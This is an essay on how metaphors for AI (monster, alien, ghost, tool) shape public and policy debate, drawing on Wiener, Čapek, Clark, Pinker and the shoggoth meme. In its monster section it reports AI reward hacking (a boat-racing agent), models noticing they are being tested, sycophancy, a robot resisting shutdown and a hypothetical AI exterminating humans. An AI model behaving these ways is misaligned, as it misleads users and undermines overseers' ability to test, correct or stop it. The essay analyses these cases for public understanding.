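# Alien, monster, ghost or tool: how metaphors for AI have shaped public and policy debate

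## What a metaphor for AI does

Metaphors for artificial intelligence describe AI systems as something else, such as a tool, an alien, a monster, a ghost, a parrot or a child. Engineers, journalists, judges and legislators all use them. People choose some of these metaphors deliberately. Since late 2022, AI researchers have shared drawings of a chatbot as a shoggoth (a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction) wearing a smiley-face mask. Other metaphors are so familiar that few speakers notice them, as when a programmer says that a system "learns", or that it "hallucinates" when its output is false. Both kinds of metaphor imply something about how dangerous AI is, who is responsible for what it does and what the law should do.

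*Metaphor* (Flusberg and Matlock, 2026), an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines metaphor as describing or understanding one thing in terms of another. The thing described is the target, and the thing that supplies the terms is the source. In "AI is an alien", AI is the target and the alien is the source. A metaphor usually matches several parts of the source to parts of the target. In "love is a journey", the lovers correspond to the travellers, their shared goals to the destination, and a break-up to the parting of ways.

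Once a metaphor matches the parts of one thing to the parts of another, conclusions about the first carry over to the second. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson call these conclusions entailments. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) gives the example "time is money". Money is a limited resource and limited resources are valuable, so anyone who thinks of time as money will also think of it as scarce and valuable, and will talk of wasting or budgeting it. In the same way, "AI is a monster" leads to "AI must be caged", because monsters must be caged, and nobody has to state or defend that conclusion.

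Lakoff and Johnson add that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights". People speak of ideas as plants, products, food and money, and although these metaphors contradict one another, each captures some part of what an idea is. So a minister who calls AI both a tool and an alien is not necessarily confused, since each metaphor may describe a different part of it.

Psychologists still disagree about how people understand metaphors. Critics of Lakoff and Johnson complain that the two draw conclusions about thought mostly from evidence about language. In one rival account, which Flusberg and Matlock summarise, people read a fresh metaphor as a comparison but a familiar one as a plain statement of what kind of thing the target is. If that is right, familiar metaphors may influence readers more than fresh ones. Someone who reads that a chatbot is a shoggoth has to work out how the two are alike,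 but would accept "The model learned from these books" without question. Yet Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases* describes how the word "learning" can make a copyright claim look as absurd as suing schoolchildren who memorise a poem.

### One harmful answer, three remedies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pains, gets advice to wait until morning, and comes to harm. What should happen next depends a good deal on what kind of thing the chatbot is.

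If the chatbot is a faulty appliance, its bad advice is like the defect that makes a toaster catch fire, and the company is like the toaster's manufacturer. The remedy is a recall and a suit against the maker. A recall is easier for a chatbot than for a toaster, since a company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can withdraw every copy in an afternoon. But a recall is meant to deal with a faulty part, and engineers cannot find the piece of the system that produced the bad answer and replace it with a sound one. The same system may have answered thousands of similar questions well.

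Comparing AI to a badly trained dog suggests restraining it and holding its owner liable. A dog acts partly on its own, and nobody expects it to have a person's judgement. Under the old common-law rule, an owner's liability for a bite often depended on whether the owner already knew the dog was dangerous. Applied to chatbots, that rule would make earlier complaints central to the case. The metaphor leaves open who the owner is, which could be the firm that trained the system, the clinic that put it on a website, or the person using it when it caused harm. Unlike the toaster metaphor, it also raises the question of how people should treat AI. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that likening AI to an animal suggests that it might deserve empathy or protection from abuse.

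If the system is an alien, the remedy is to contain it and study it before letting the public talk to it. Maas lists inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception as the themes that the alien image puts in front of policymakers. On this view, the system's advice only looked like advice, nobody knows what produced it, and more training might teach the system to hide the problem. The metaphor also makes liability easy to overlook, because aliens have no manufacturer, whereas a company trained this system, tested it and sold access to it.

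### Frames, and the trouble with neutral wording

The three versions differ in more than the remedy. Each is what the political scientist Robert Entman would call a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a matter and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable or memorable. Frames typically define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. The appliance version does all four: there is a defect, careless manufacture caused it, the maker is at fault, and a recall will fix it. A metaphor is an efficient way to frame a matter because a single noun can convey what would otherwise take several sentences.

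A framing effect is a measured difference in opinion between people given different presentations of the same matter. Entman retells the best-known case, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The cautious option drew 72 percent when it was worded "200 people will be saved" and 22 percent when it was worded "400 people will die".

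Those two wordings describe the same outcome, so the result looks like a plain mistake in reasoning. The metaphors "appliance" and "alien", however, carry different information about what the chatbot is. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, regard most framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things, and that seems the right starting point for metaphors. A reader who wants stricter rules after reading that AI is an alien has not necessarily been fooled; that depends on whether AI is like an alien in the relevant way.

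There are two reasons to be cautious about claims that a metaphor has changed minds. Entman warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee an influence on the audience, so counting monster metaphors in newspapers does not show how they affected readers. Some famous findings on wording are also shaky. In a 1974 experiment, people who heard that two cars had "smashed" estimated their speed at 40.8 miles per hour on average, against 31.8 for those who heard "contacted", but Flusberg and colleagues report that later studies have not consistently replicated the result.

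Even the sentence "a chatbot gives harmful advice" is not neutral, because it uses anthropomorphic language, wording that gives an AI system human abilities or traits. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) distinguish wording that describes cognition ("thinks", "ignores"), wording that describes communication ("told me", "lied"), and sentences that present the system as the one acting ("the model creates realistic video"). Such sentences attribute agency, the capacity to act on goals of one's own, and Bender and Inie argue that this obscures the people who build and use the system. They also quote an older complaint from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 mocked colleagues for naming a piece of code "UNDERSTAND". He suggested naming it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it understood something.

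Their remedy is to describe what people use a system to do, and to ask what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". This makes responsibility clearer, but it isn't neutral. Describing something only by its uses treats it as a tool, and whether AI is merely a tool is part of what people are arguing about. Anthropomorphic thinking has also been useful in research, where the comparison with human reasoning helped lead researchers to have models work through problems in written steps.

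AI systems also produce humanlike language themselves, so it doesn't all come from journalists and marketing departments. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human, based on 395 examples of computer output that people had described as humanlike or harmful. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, produced the lines "Please don't hate me. Please don't judge me." Reporters can avoid writing that a chatbot pleads, but it is harder to stop users from reading lines like these as a plea.

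### How a language model is made

Today's chatbots are built on language models, and nearly every image of them is partly a claim about how they are made. A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers. Developers run text through it, from web pages, books and computer code, and at each point the model computes a guess at the next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure compares the guess with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. After trillions of words the model can continue almost any text plausibly, though it will as readily continue a quarrel as answer a question. In the next stage, known as post-training, developers give it examples of good answers. They also have it produce many answers, score each one, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the "reward", may come from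 human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Developers choose the text and the rewards, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line and cannot simply work it out afterwards by inspecting the numbers.

Each metaphor highlights part of how a model is made. The phrase "stochastic parrot", coined in 2021 for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, describes the prediction stage. The trained dog describes the reward stage. The ghost metaphor reflects the model's origin in writing that people left behind. Alien and monster metaphors emphasise that nobody wrote the model's behaviour into it, while the tool metaphor emphasises that people chose the training text and rewards for a purpose.

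Metaphors for AI can be checked against evidence, at least in part. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) offers a counterexample to the parrot metaphor in AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves of human players, a clear case of parroting. It then played against itself and became better than the humans it had copied. This shows that a system can start with imitation and go beyond it. The example shows less about chatbots, because Go has a rule that determines who won, while there is no such rule for judging whether advice about chest pains was good. Still, the point has gained weight, since heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes gains in capability as coming increasingly from post-training, the part of training that the parrot metaphor leaves out.

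The child is a gentler metaphor, but it has its own problem. Children and models both learn by imitating examples, but GenLaw's *Metaphors* notes that developers improve a model by making it bigger, which has no equivalent in child development. Making a model bigger can improve it abruptly. Windows on Theory notes that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 13 billion adjustable numbers scored 9.2 percent on three-digit subtraction, while a version with 175 billion scored 94.2 percent.

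### Maas's atlas

Maas's review remains the usual starting point for studying these comparisons in policy. His "atlas" lists 55 analogies for AI in five categories, with the concerns each tends to raise among policymakers. Essence covers what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien, a trick). Operation covers how it works (an agent, an evolutionary process, a pattern-matcher). Relation covers how people stand towards it (a tool, an animal, a slave, "mind children"). Function covers its uses (an adviser, a weapon, the new electricity). Impact covers its side effects (a pollutant, a usurper of human decisions, a cause of global catastrophe).

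Maas's atlas lists the alien under essence and the tool under relation. Arguments over metaphors tend to miss that these two concern different questions, and a person could consistently hold that AI is alien in its workings and that people should treat it as a tool. The atlas has no row for monsters or ghosts. The closest entry to both is the demon, which Maas lists with "god-like AI" under supernatural entities. The monster is also close to the row for AI as "our creation".

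Maas also sets out five stages at which metaphors enter policy, beginning well before any law. He argues that metaphors shape innovation by steering money and talent. In the Soviet Union, for example, campaigners in the early 1950s denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between man and machine, and Soviet science came to see computers as "tools to think with". The Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, when the American defence agency DARPA was already four years into a billion-dollar programme for "machines that think". It is hard to say how much of this was due to the metaphor and how much to the anti-American politics that favoured it.

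Next, metaphors influence who studies a technology. The likeness between software code and legal text, for example, drew lawyers into the study of code. Metaphors then help to set the agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines made considerable progress by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, while similar efforts around "killer robots" have achieved less. During policymaking, metaphors make some measures look natural. Calling AI a "product" suggests using product-safety law, which, Maas warns, may miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that no one would file as consumer complaints. Finally, metaphors matter in legislatures and courts, where comparing a chatbot to a search engine or to an author could decide whether its maker is liable.

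Replacing metaphors with technical definitions does not avoid the problem. Krafft and colleagues, whom Maas cites, found that AI researchers tend to define AI by what it technically does, while policymakers tend to define it by its likeness to human performance. The policymakers' definition may incline them to focus on future threats.

Maas does not rank the metaphors. He writes that in some sense a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is a reasonable rule for a survey but probably too generous in general, because a metaphor can imply factual claims that may be false. Maas himself warns that analogies can mislead by implying traits that AI does not have. In one of his examples, artists who sued the makers of image generators described the programs as collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, and critics replied that the programs store no such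 copies.

### The four images

Most of the argument about AI's danger, responsibility and law uses four of the many metaphors for it, namely alien, monster, ghost and tool. Much of the imagery comes from fiction. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and argues that such stories shape what the public imagines. The metaphors also differ in how human they make AI seem. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, a running record on the blog Making Science Public, places them on a scale with the calculator at the bottom and the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, near the top.

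| Image | Source | A prominent user | Conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster | The golem; Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) | Norbert Wiener, mathematician, in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) | Makers must answer for a creation that may escape their control |
| Alien | Lovecraft's shoggoth, in *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936) | Tetraspace, the Twitter user who drew the masked shoggoth (December 2022) | Distrust the friendly surface; contain the thing and study it |
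| Ghost | Spirits of the dead, in folklore of every period | Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher (October 2025) | Expect an echo of human writing, without an animal's drives |
| Tool | Hand tools and machines | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, before the US Senate (May 2023) | Responsibility stays with the people who make and use it |

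## AI as a monster of our own making

Most of the monsters that people compare to AI were made by someone. In some of these stories, which are much older than computers, the creature turns against its maker, while in others it causes disaster by doing exactly what its maker told it to do. People who bring up Frankenstein or the golem in arguments about AI often confuse these two dangers, although they call for different precautions. Watching a machine for signs of rebellion, for instance, does not prevent the harm caused by a badly worded order.

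### Creatures that rebel

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with holy words or letters. The most famous belongs to Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, though storytellers seem to have attached it to him only in the nineteenth century. In the usual telling, the golem works as a servant and guard, and the rabbi takes the slip bearing God's name out of its mouth before every Sabbath. One week he forgets, and the golem runs wild until he pulls the name out. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem obeys its owner throughout but grows a little every day, until he can no longer reach the life-giving word on its forehead. He orders it to take off his boots and rubs out a letter as it stoops, but the falling clay kills him.

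Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the source of the modern monster metaphor, though people who cite it tend to remember the creature's rebellion better than its cause. Victor Frankenstein gives life to a creature, recoils from the look of it and runs away. The creature learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family, tries to befriend them and is beaten. It starts killing the people Victor loves only after that, and it tells him, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." On this reading, Victor's offence is neglect. The comparison, which appears in the opening recital of a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robots, can therefore support the demand that nobody build such a thing or the demand that whoever builds it look after it.

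Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) moves the creation of artificial beings from the workshop to the factory. As Bender notes, its robots are biological rather than metal, and a company on a remote island sells them as cheap labour. (The Czech word *robota* means forced labour.) The robots work without complaint until one of the company's scientists alters some of them to be more like people. The altered robots then lead a revolt that leaves a single human alive. Čapek evidently thought a revolt needed explaining, and he attributed it to the human feelings the robots had been given.

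In the introduction to his collection *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), Isaac Asimov complained of the endless pulp magazine stories he had read as a young man in which robots were created and destroyed their creator. He argued that engineers would put safeguards on robots, just as they put hilts on knives. His own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in full in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless that would break the first law; and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

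The story then shows the laws going wrong. Two men on Mercury need selenium to survive, and they send a robot to fetch some without stressing how much depends on it. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its instinct to protect itself. When it meets danger near the selenium pool, it circles at the distance where that instinct balances the casually given order. Asimov had removed the rebellion from the robot story, but the robot's behavior still put the men's lives at risk.

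### Wiener's obedient machine

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued seriously that real computers could cause this kind of trouble. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) urged readers to reject entirely an assumption he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine must always remain under its maker's control because nothing can come out of it that nobody put in.

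Wiener's evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up such things as pieces won, freedom to move and squares commanded, each with its own weight, and then makes the move with the highest score. Samuel's program also stopped from time to time to go back over the record of past games and change the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen which features to score but not their final weights, and could hardly have done so, since he was by then the weaker player. Today's developers use a far larger version of the same procedure to adjust the numbers in a language model.

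Wiener granted that people can probably work out, sooner or later, why any machine does what it does. But machines act faster than people can follow, and an explanation that arrives after the machine has finished its task can't prevent harm. This can happen even when the machine is no more intelligent than its users. Wiener compared the problem to a driver who understands cars well but reacts too slowly and hits a wall.

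An off switch does not solve this, because the person holding it has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which someone with sound muscles may be unable to stand because the nerves no longer signal where the legs are. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine can have a working switch but lack the information needed to use it.

The owner therefore has to get the instruction right at the start, and Wiener's stories are all about people who did not. Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it and nearly drowns. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation after machinery kills their son.

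Wiener worried most about a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would not survive enough of them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that "the purpose put into the machine" had better be the one "which we really desire", because there may be no chance to correct it.

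None of these steps requires the machine to want anything. One passage of the article comes closer to the rebellion stories. Wiener wrote that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up running the lives of duller Roman masters. Even here, the master loses control by relying on someone with better judgement, not through an uprising.

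Wiener returned to the subject in the last year of his life with *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which won a posthumous National Book Award (The Marginalian, 2019). He calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem" and compares automation to magic that grants what people ask for, whatever they meant. He also considers why people hand decisions over to machines. Some, whom he calls gadget worshippers, simply admire machines. Others want to escape blame, like castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat, or a firing squad given a few blank cartridges so that each man can think he fired one. Wiener expected the official who starts a nuclear war to ease his conscience in the same way, by leaving the choice to a device. So although he called the machine a golem, he held the people who chose to rely on it responsible.

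He was also sceptical of "failsafe" design, which arranges for a device to break in a harmless way, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. Such designs protect only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. His remedy was to keep people involved. He would not have wanted to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over. He thought a translating machine should learn from an expert who corrects it, as a teacher corrects pupils. He saw no need for a diagnostic machine to finish a diagnosis without a doctor, and predicted that a machine that did so would sooner or later cause many deaths.

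### The demon

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He added that in all the stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, it doesn't work out.

A demon, unlike a golem, already exists and has its own purposes before anyone summons it. The demon metaphor therefore explains little about how engineers build AI and gives them nothing to fix, whereas in Wiener's version they can at least try to specify the purpose better. In the demon metaphor, the summoner is still to blame. Musk drew a fairly mild conclusion from it, that there should be some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. Despite his warning, he helped to found OpenAI the next year and started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

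Wiener had already looked at the religious version more closely. In orthodox Jewish and Christian belief the Devil is one of God's own creatures, and in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost* he plays a game against God for human souls. Wiener reasoned that the game is a sham if God is all-powerful, but that if it is real, a creator can lose to something he made and gave its powers. He thought the inventor of a learning machine was in roughly that position. He also used sorcery as the name for a modern sin. Believers condemned the Black Mass because it turned a good power to selfish ends, and Wiener objected on the same grounds to using automation merely for personal profit or to let loose nuclear war. He noted that the Inquisition would have burned the maker of a learning machine two centuries earlier, whereas an inventor could now practice this sorcery safely if he convinced a computer company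 that it was useful.

### Jack Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leads the company's policy work. He used the monster metaphor in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech to a conference in Berkeley in October 2025 (Clark, 2025). He began by recalling how, as a child, he saw shapes in his dark bedroom and took them for creatures that meant him harm. When he turned on the light, he found a pile of clothes on a chair, or a bookshelf, or a lampshade.

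Clark said that humanity is now the child, and that when the light goes on the creatures are still there. He said many people would rather believe the creatures are a pile of clothes, and some are spending a great deal of money to persuade the public that AI is just a tool for the economy to use. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that people made this creature themselves, and that anyone who refuses to believe in it is sure to lose.

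He said he had come to this view reluctantly. He had covered data centres as a technology journalist before joining OpenAI soon after its founding. For a decade he had watched systems gain abilities each time their developers used more computing power, and he had stopped expecting that to end. He called himself an optimist, meaning that he thought very powerful AI was possible and might come soon.

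Part of Clark's evidence was situational awareness, which shows up when a model's output indicates that it has registered what it is or that someone is testing it. Signs of this had jumped with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released the month before. A newsletter essay on the speech, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, puts the scores at about 12 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and under 4 percent for an earlier Anthropic model. Clark compared it to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says, "I am a hammer, how interesting!" In the same passage he described AI as something that people grow more than make. The pile of clothes was beginning to move, he said, and "I am sure it is coming to life".

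The hammer joke makes the result look stranger than it is. Developers train a model on a large part of everything that people have written, including a great deal about AI, and then train it to answer as an AI assistant, so it can be expected to produce sentences about being one. The narrower worry is that if a model can tell when it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

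Clark's other main example was a boat-racing video game. In December 2016 he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, published a recording of a program that they had trained to play the game by rewarding it for its score. Instead of finishing the race, the boat drove to the middle of the course, ran through a barrel worth a lot of points, turned hard, hit some walls, caught fire and returned to the barrel, repeating this indefinitely. Clark said that he sees no difference between that boat and a language model whose training rewards something that only roughly matches being helpful. To illustrate, he described a friend who, in manic episodes, announces that he is off to work in Antarctica. Clark tells him to sleep on it, whereas a chatbot might well tell him that he is absolutely right.

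The boat shows the same problem as Wiener's bottle factory, and it can be explained without a creature. It also shows a gap in Wiener's remedy for translating machines. Developers now do much as he advised and have people judge a model's answers, but those judgements become a score, and a model can learn to give answers that the judges rate highly instead of answers that help people. Clark moved closer to the rebellion stories only when he turned to the future. AI systems already write some of the code for their successors, and although he said they do not now want a say in how those successors turn out, he could not rule out that they would one day.

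After the speech, Clark was asked whether AI systems are truly self-aware, and he put his answer at the start of the published text. He wrote that his argument does not depend on whether they are. In his view, behaviour that nobody can fully explain or predict is frightening whether it comes from inner awareness or from some odd imitation of a person, and his policy would be the same either way. This position is sensible, and it withdraws much of what his line about the thing coming to life had suggested.

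Clark's policy proposals can be judged separately from the monster story. People in monster stories cage the creature or hunt it down, but Clark talked about making peace with it and taming it, and he never asked for a ban. He described a relative of his wife's, a schoolteacher, who had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and honking and screaming at it to no effect. He thought many people must have similar dreams, and that AI companies should spend less time pressing their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He then wanted the public to force the companies to disclose information about the things that worried people. Those worried about jobs should demand economic data, those worried about mental health or children should demand monitoring of the companies' platforms, and those worried about AI with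 the wrong goals should demand details of that. Clark expected some crisis to come and wanted these rules in place before it did.

*Should we be afraid of AI?* describes a mixed reaction, including an accusation of self-interested fear-mongering from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Another critic wrote that Clark was mystifying "fundamentally engineered systems" and that nobody calls air travel or stock markets mystical because they are hard to predict. This is a fair criticism of the word "mysterious", since Clark had offered only two options, a creature or a simple and predictable machine, and plenty of machines are neither. It is a much weaker objection to his policy. Clark was asking for rules like those that make airlines report accidents and listed companies publish accounts, which exist because outsiders cannot otherwise tell what is going on inside those companies.

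### Does the fear project human motives?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks the AI monster is modeled on ourselves. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Humans want to beat their rivals and accumulate resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced their brains. A machine without that history, he argues, has no reason to want to enslave anybody. He places the fear in a tradition of dark warnings that goes back to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues similarly that tales of AI acquiring a will to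 survive reveal more about people than about language models.

The argument became a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined. In his reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", and in November he published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Later that month, Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, presented a podcast with Pinker whose opening question was whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

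The objection is strong against the rebellion stories. Čapek's robots revolt only after a scientist gives them human feelings, and Musk's demon is malicious from the start. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambition, rivalry and fear of death, so they could acquire something resembling human motives without natural selection. Whether they do is a question for experiments, since a system's intelligence alone does not settle it.

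Wiener's argument is harder to dismiss in this way, because the apprentice's broom has no motives. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a recent statement of the case. It locates the danger in very capable AI that pursues the wrong goals, whether or not it hates anyone.

Pinker rejects scenarios in which an AI causes disaster by following orders too literally, calling them self-refuting. In one, an AI told to keep up the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, the well-known paperclip maximiser, an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as material. Pinker says these scenarios assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be stupid enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to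 understand what its makers meant. He argues that working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence.

Pinker is right that fairy tales about wishes are dated. A current chatbot would know that a couple who ask for £200 want their son to survive. But the boat was given only a score to raise, so it had no instruction to misunderstand. Pinker's own distinction between goals and intelligence also counts against him, because if the two are separate, a system could understand what its makers meant and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded.

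Pinker's point about testing is stronger. Tests are meant to catch failures, and Amodei and Clark caught the boat's unintended behaviour on a screen recording. Pinker adds that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks, because engineers and governments kept learning from failures. But Wiener worried about failures that nobody recognises in time, and a model that can tell a test from ordinary use makes those more likely.

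Pinker's reassurance in 2019 also rested partly on AI's limits, since he described it as restricted to problems that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That is no longer true. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. This refutes Pinker's argument about AI's abilities but does not affect his argument about its motives.

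People still disagree about how an over-literal machine could do more than local damage. The owner of the bottle factory lost his money, but he could shut the factory. For something worse to happen, people would have to give the machine control of something as dangerous as the nuclear button, or the machine would have to resist correction. Pinker's advice is not to build an AI that has unlimited power and that nobody can tamper with. The usual reply is that a machine could resist correction because it is trying to follow its orders. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot ordered to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

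The scenario Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay has the same logic. It comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because the remaining humans have become "too much of an impediment". The AI shows no hatred and no wish to rule, but unlike the boat circling its barrel, it pursues its goal across the whole world for years. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligent AI would very likely be goal-directed in something like this way, and their case depends far more on that claim than on any claim about malice.

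## AI as an alien mind

People who call AI an alien usually mean that its mind works unlike a human mind, whereas monster stories are about what a creature does to its maker. An AI could be alien in this sense whether it is friendly or hostile.

The difference matters because people predict one another by assuming a shared nature. Parents who see a babysitter stay patient with a screaming toddler will probably trust her in a power cut too, because experience has taught them that someone who is kind and sensible in one situation is usually so in others. Nobody has that experience with a mind that came about in some other way, so its good behaviour in one situation is weaker evidence about the next. The word "alien" can also suggest a threat, since aliens in popular fiction often come to invade, as in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898).

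### The shoggoth

The best-known image of AI as an alien began as a reply on Twitter on 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* records the exchange. One user wrote that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and so had modified it to be understandable. Another, Tetraspace, replied with a crude drawing of two identical creatures covered in tentacles and eyes. They are labelled "GPT-3" and "GPT-3 + RLHF", and the second holds up a small smiley-face mask.

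Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training in which the model is rewarded for answers that human raters prefer. The creature's body represents the model that comes out of predicting huge quantities of text, and the mask represents the polite manner that developers add afterwards. In January 2023 another user gave the masked creature a speech bubble: "I simply exhibit the behaviors that were engineered into my programming by my creators." In February the user anthrupad drew a more elaborate version, in which the creature represents the prediction stage, a small human face represents the training on examples of good answers, and a smiley captioned "cherry on top" represents RLHF.

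Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, followed the image through 1,271 posts and found that the comparison predated Tetraspace's drawing. In 2015 Google released DeepDream, a tool that turned photographs into swirling animal hybrids with too many eyes, and a Reddit user asked whether the computer behind one such picture had "created Shoggoth". That comment likened the tool's output to a shoggoth, whereas Tetraspace's drawing shows the model itself as one. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used anthrupad's diagram in March 2023 to explain how developers train chatbots, and her posts drew nearly 700,000 views. Elon Musk also posted a version of the image, then deleted it.

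The drawing reached general readers on 30 May 2023, when the columnist Kevin Roose wrote about it in the *New York Times* under the headline "Why an Octopus-like Creature Has Come to Symbolize the State of A.I." Tetraspace told him that the shoggoth stood for something that thinks in a way totally different from humans. Tetraspace had also been thinking of Lovecraft's most powerful beings, who are dangerous because they are indifferent to people and have other priorities. Earlier that year, a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had sent Roose messages about wanting to be free and alive. Farrell and Shalizi write in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

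The main aliens in Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* are the Old Ones, not the shoggoths. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of the Old Ones, who came to Earth from space before it had any life. The Old Ones manufactured shoggoths as slaves and controlled them by hypnotic suggestion. Shoggoths were masses of jelly, about fifteen feet across, that could form whatever limbs or organs a job required. Over the ages they acquired some intelligence by accident and began to reshape themselves without orders. The Old Ones subdued them in a war and went on using them, but the shoggoths outlived their masters. The explorers find that the shoggoths have no voice except an imitation of the Old Ones' speech. By then the narrator has come to see the Old Ones as fellow scientists, and exclaims that "whatever they had been, they were men!"

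The shoggoth, which now represents an alien mind, started out as a manufactured servant, much like Čapek's robots. It suits a chatbot rather well because it is a mimic that can take on any role, and nobody designed its intelligence. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on Lovecraft's backstory, compares the shoggoths' revolt to the malfunction of a badly calibrated machine. Lovecraft is less clear, since he also gives the shoggoths an "occasionally stubborn volition".

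The shoggoth drawing gets the proportions about right, because the prediction stage uses far more text than the later stages. But the mask is misleading. RLHF adjusts the same numbers that the prediction stage set, so there is no separate layer to remove, and it can change what the model does as well as how it sounds. The drawing also leaves open what, if anything, is behind the mask. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lesson from a course on post-training, describes three possibilities. Post-training might hide a stable agent that was already there, select one of the many characters a model can play, or build a default character in a system that has no single self.

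The drawing suggests a hidden agent, and people objected to this early on. In March 2023 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, asked in *Why do we assume there is a real shoggoth behind the LLM* what evidence favoured a separate intelligence over a pile of masks. One commenter replied that the shoggoth had always been made entirely of masks, which was why it had so many eyes. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something underneath them must be doing the acting. That is true, but whatever does the computing need not have aims, just as a games console computes every character in a game without having aims of its own.

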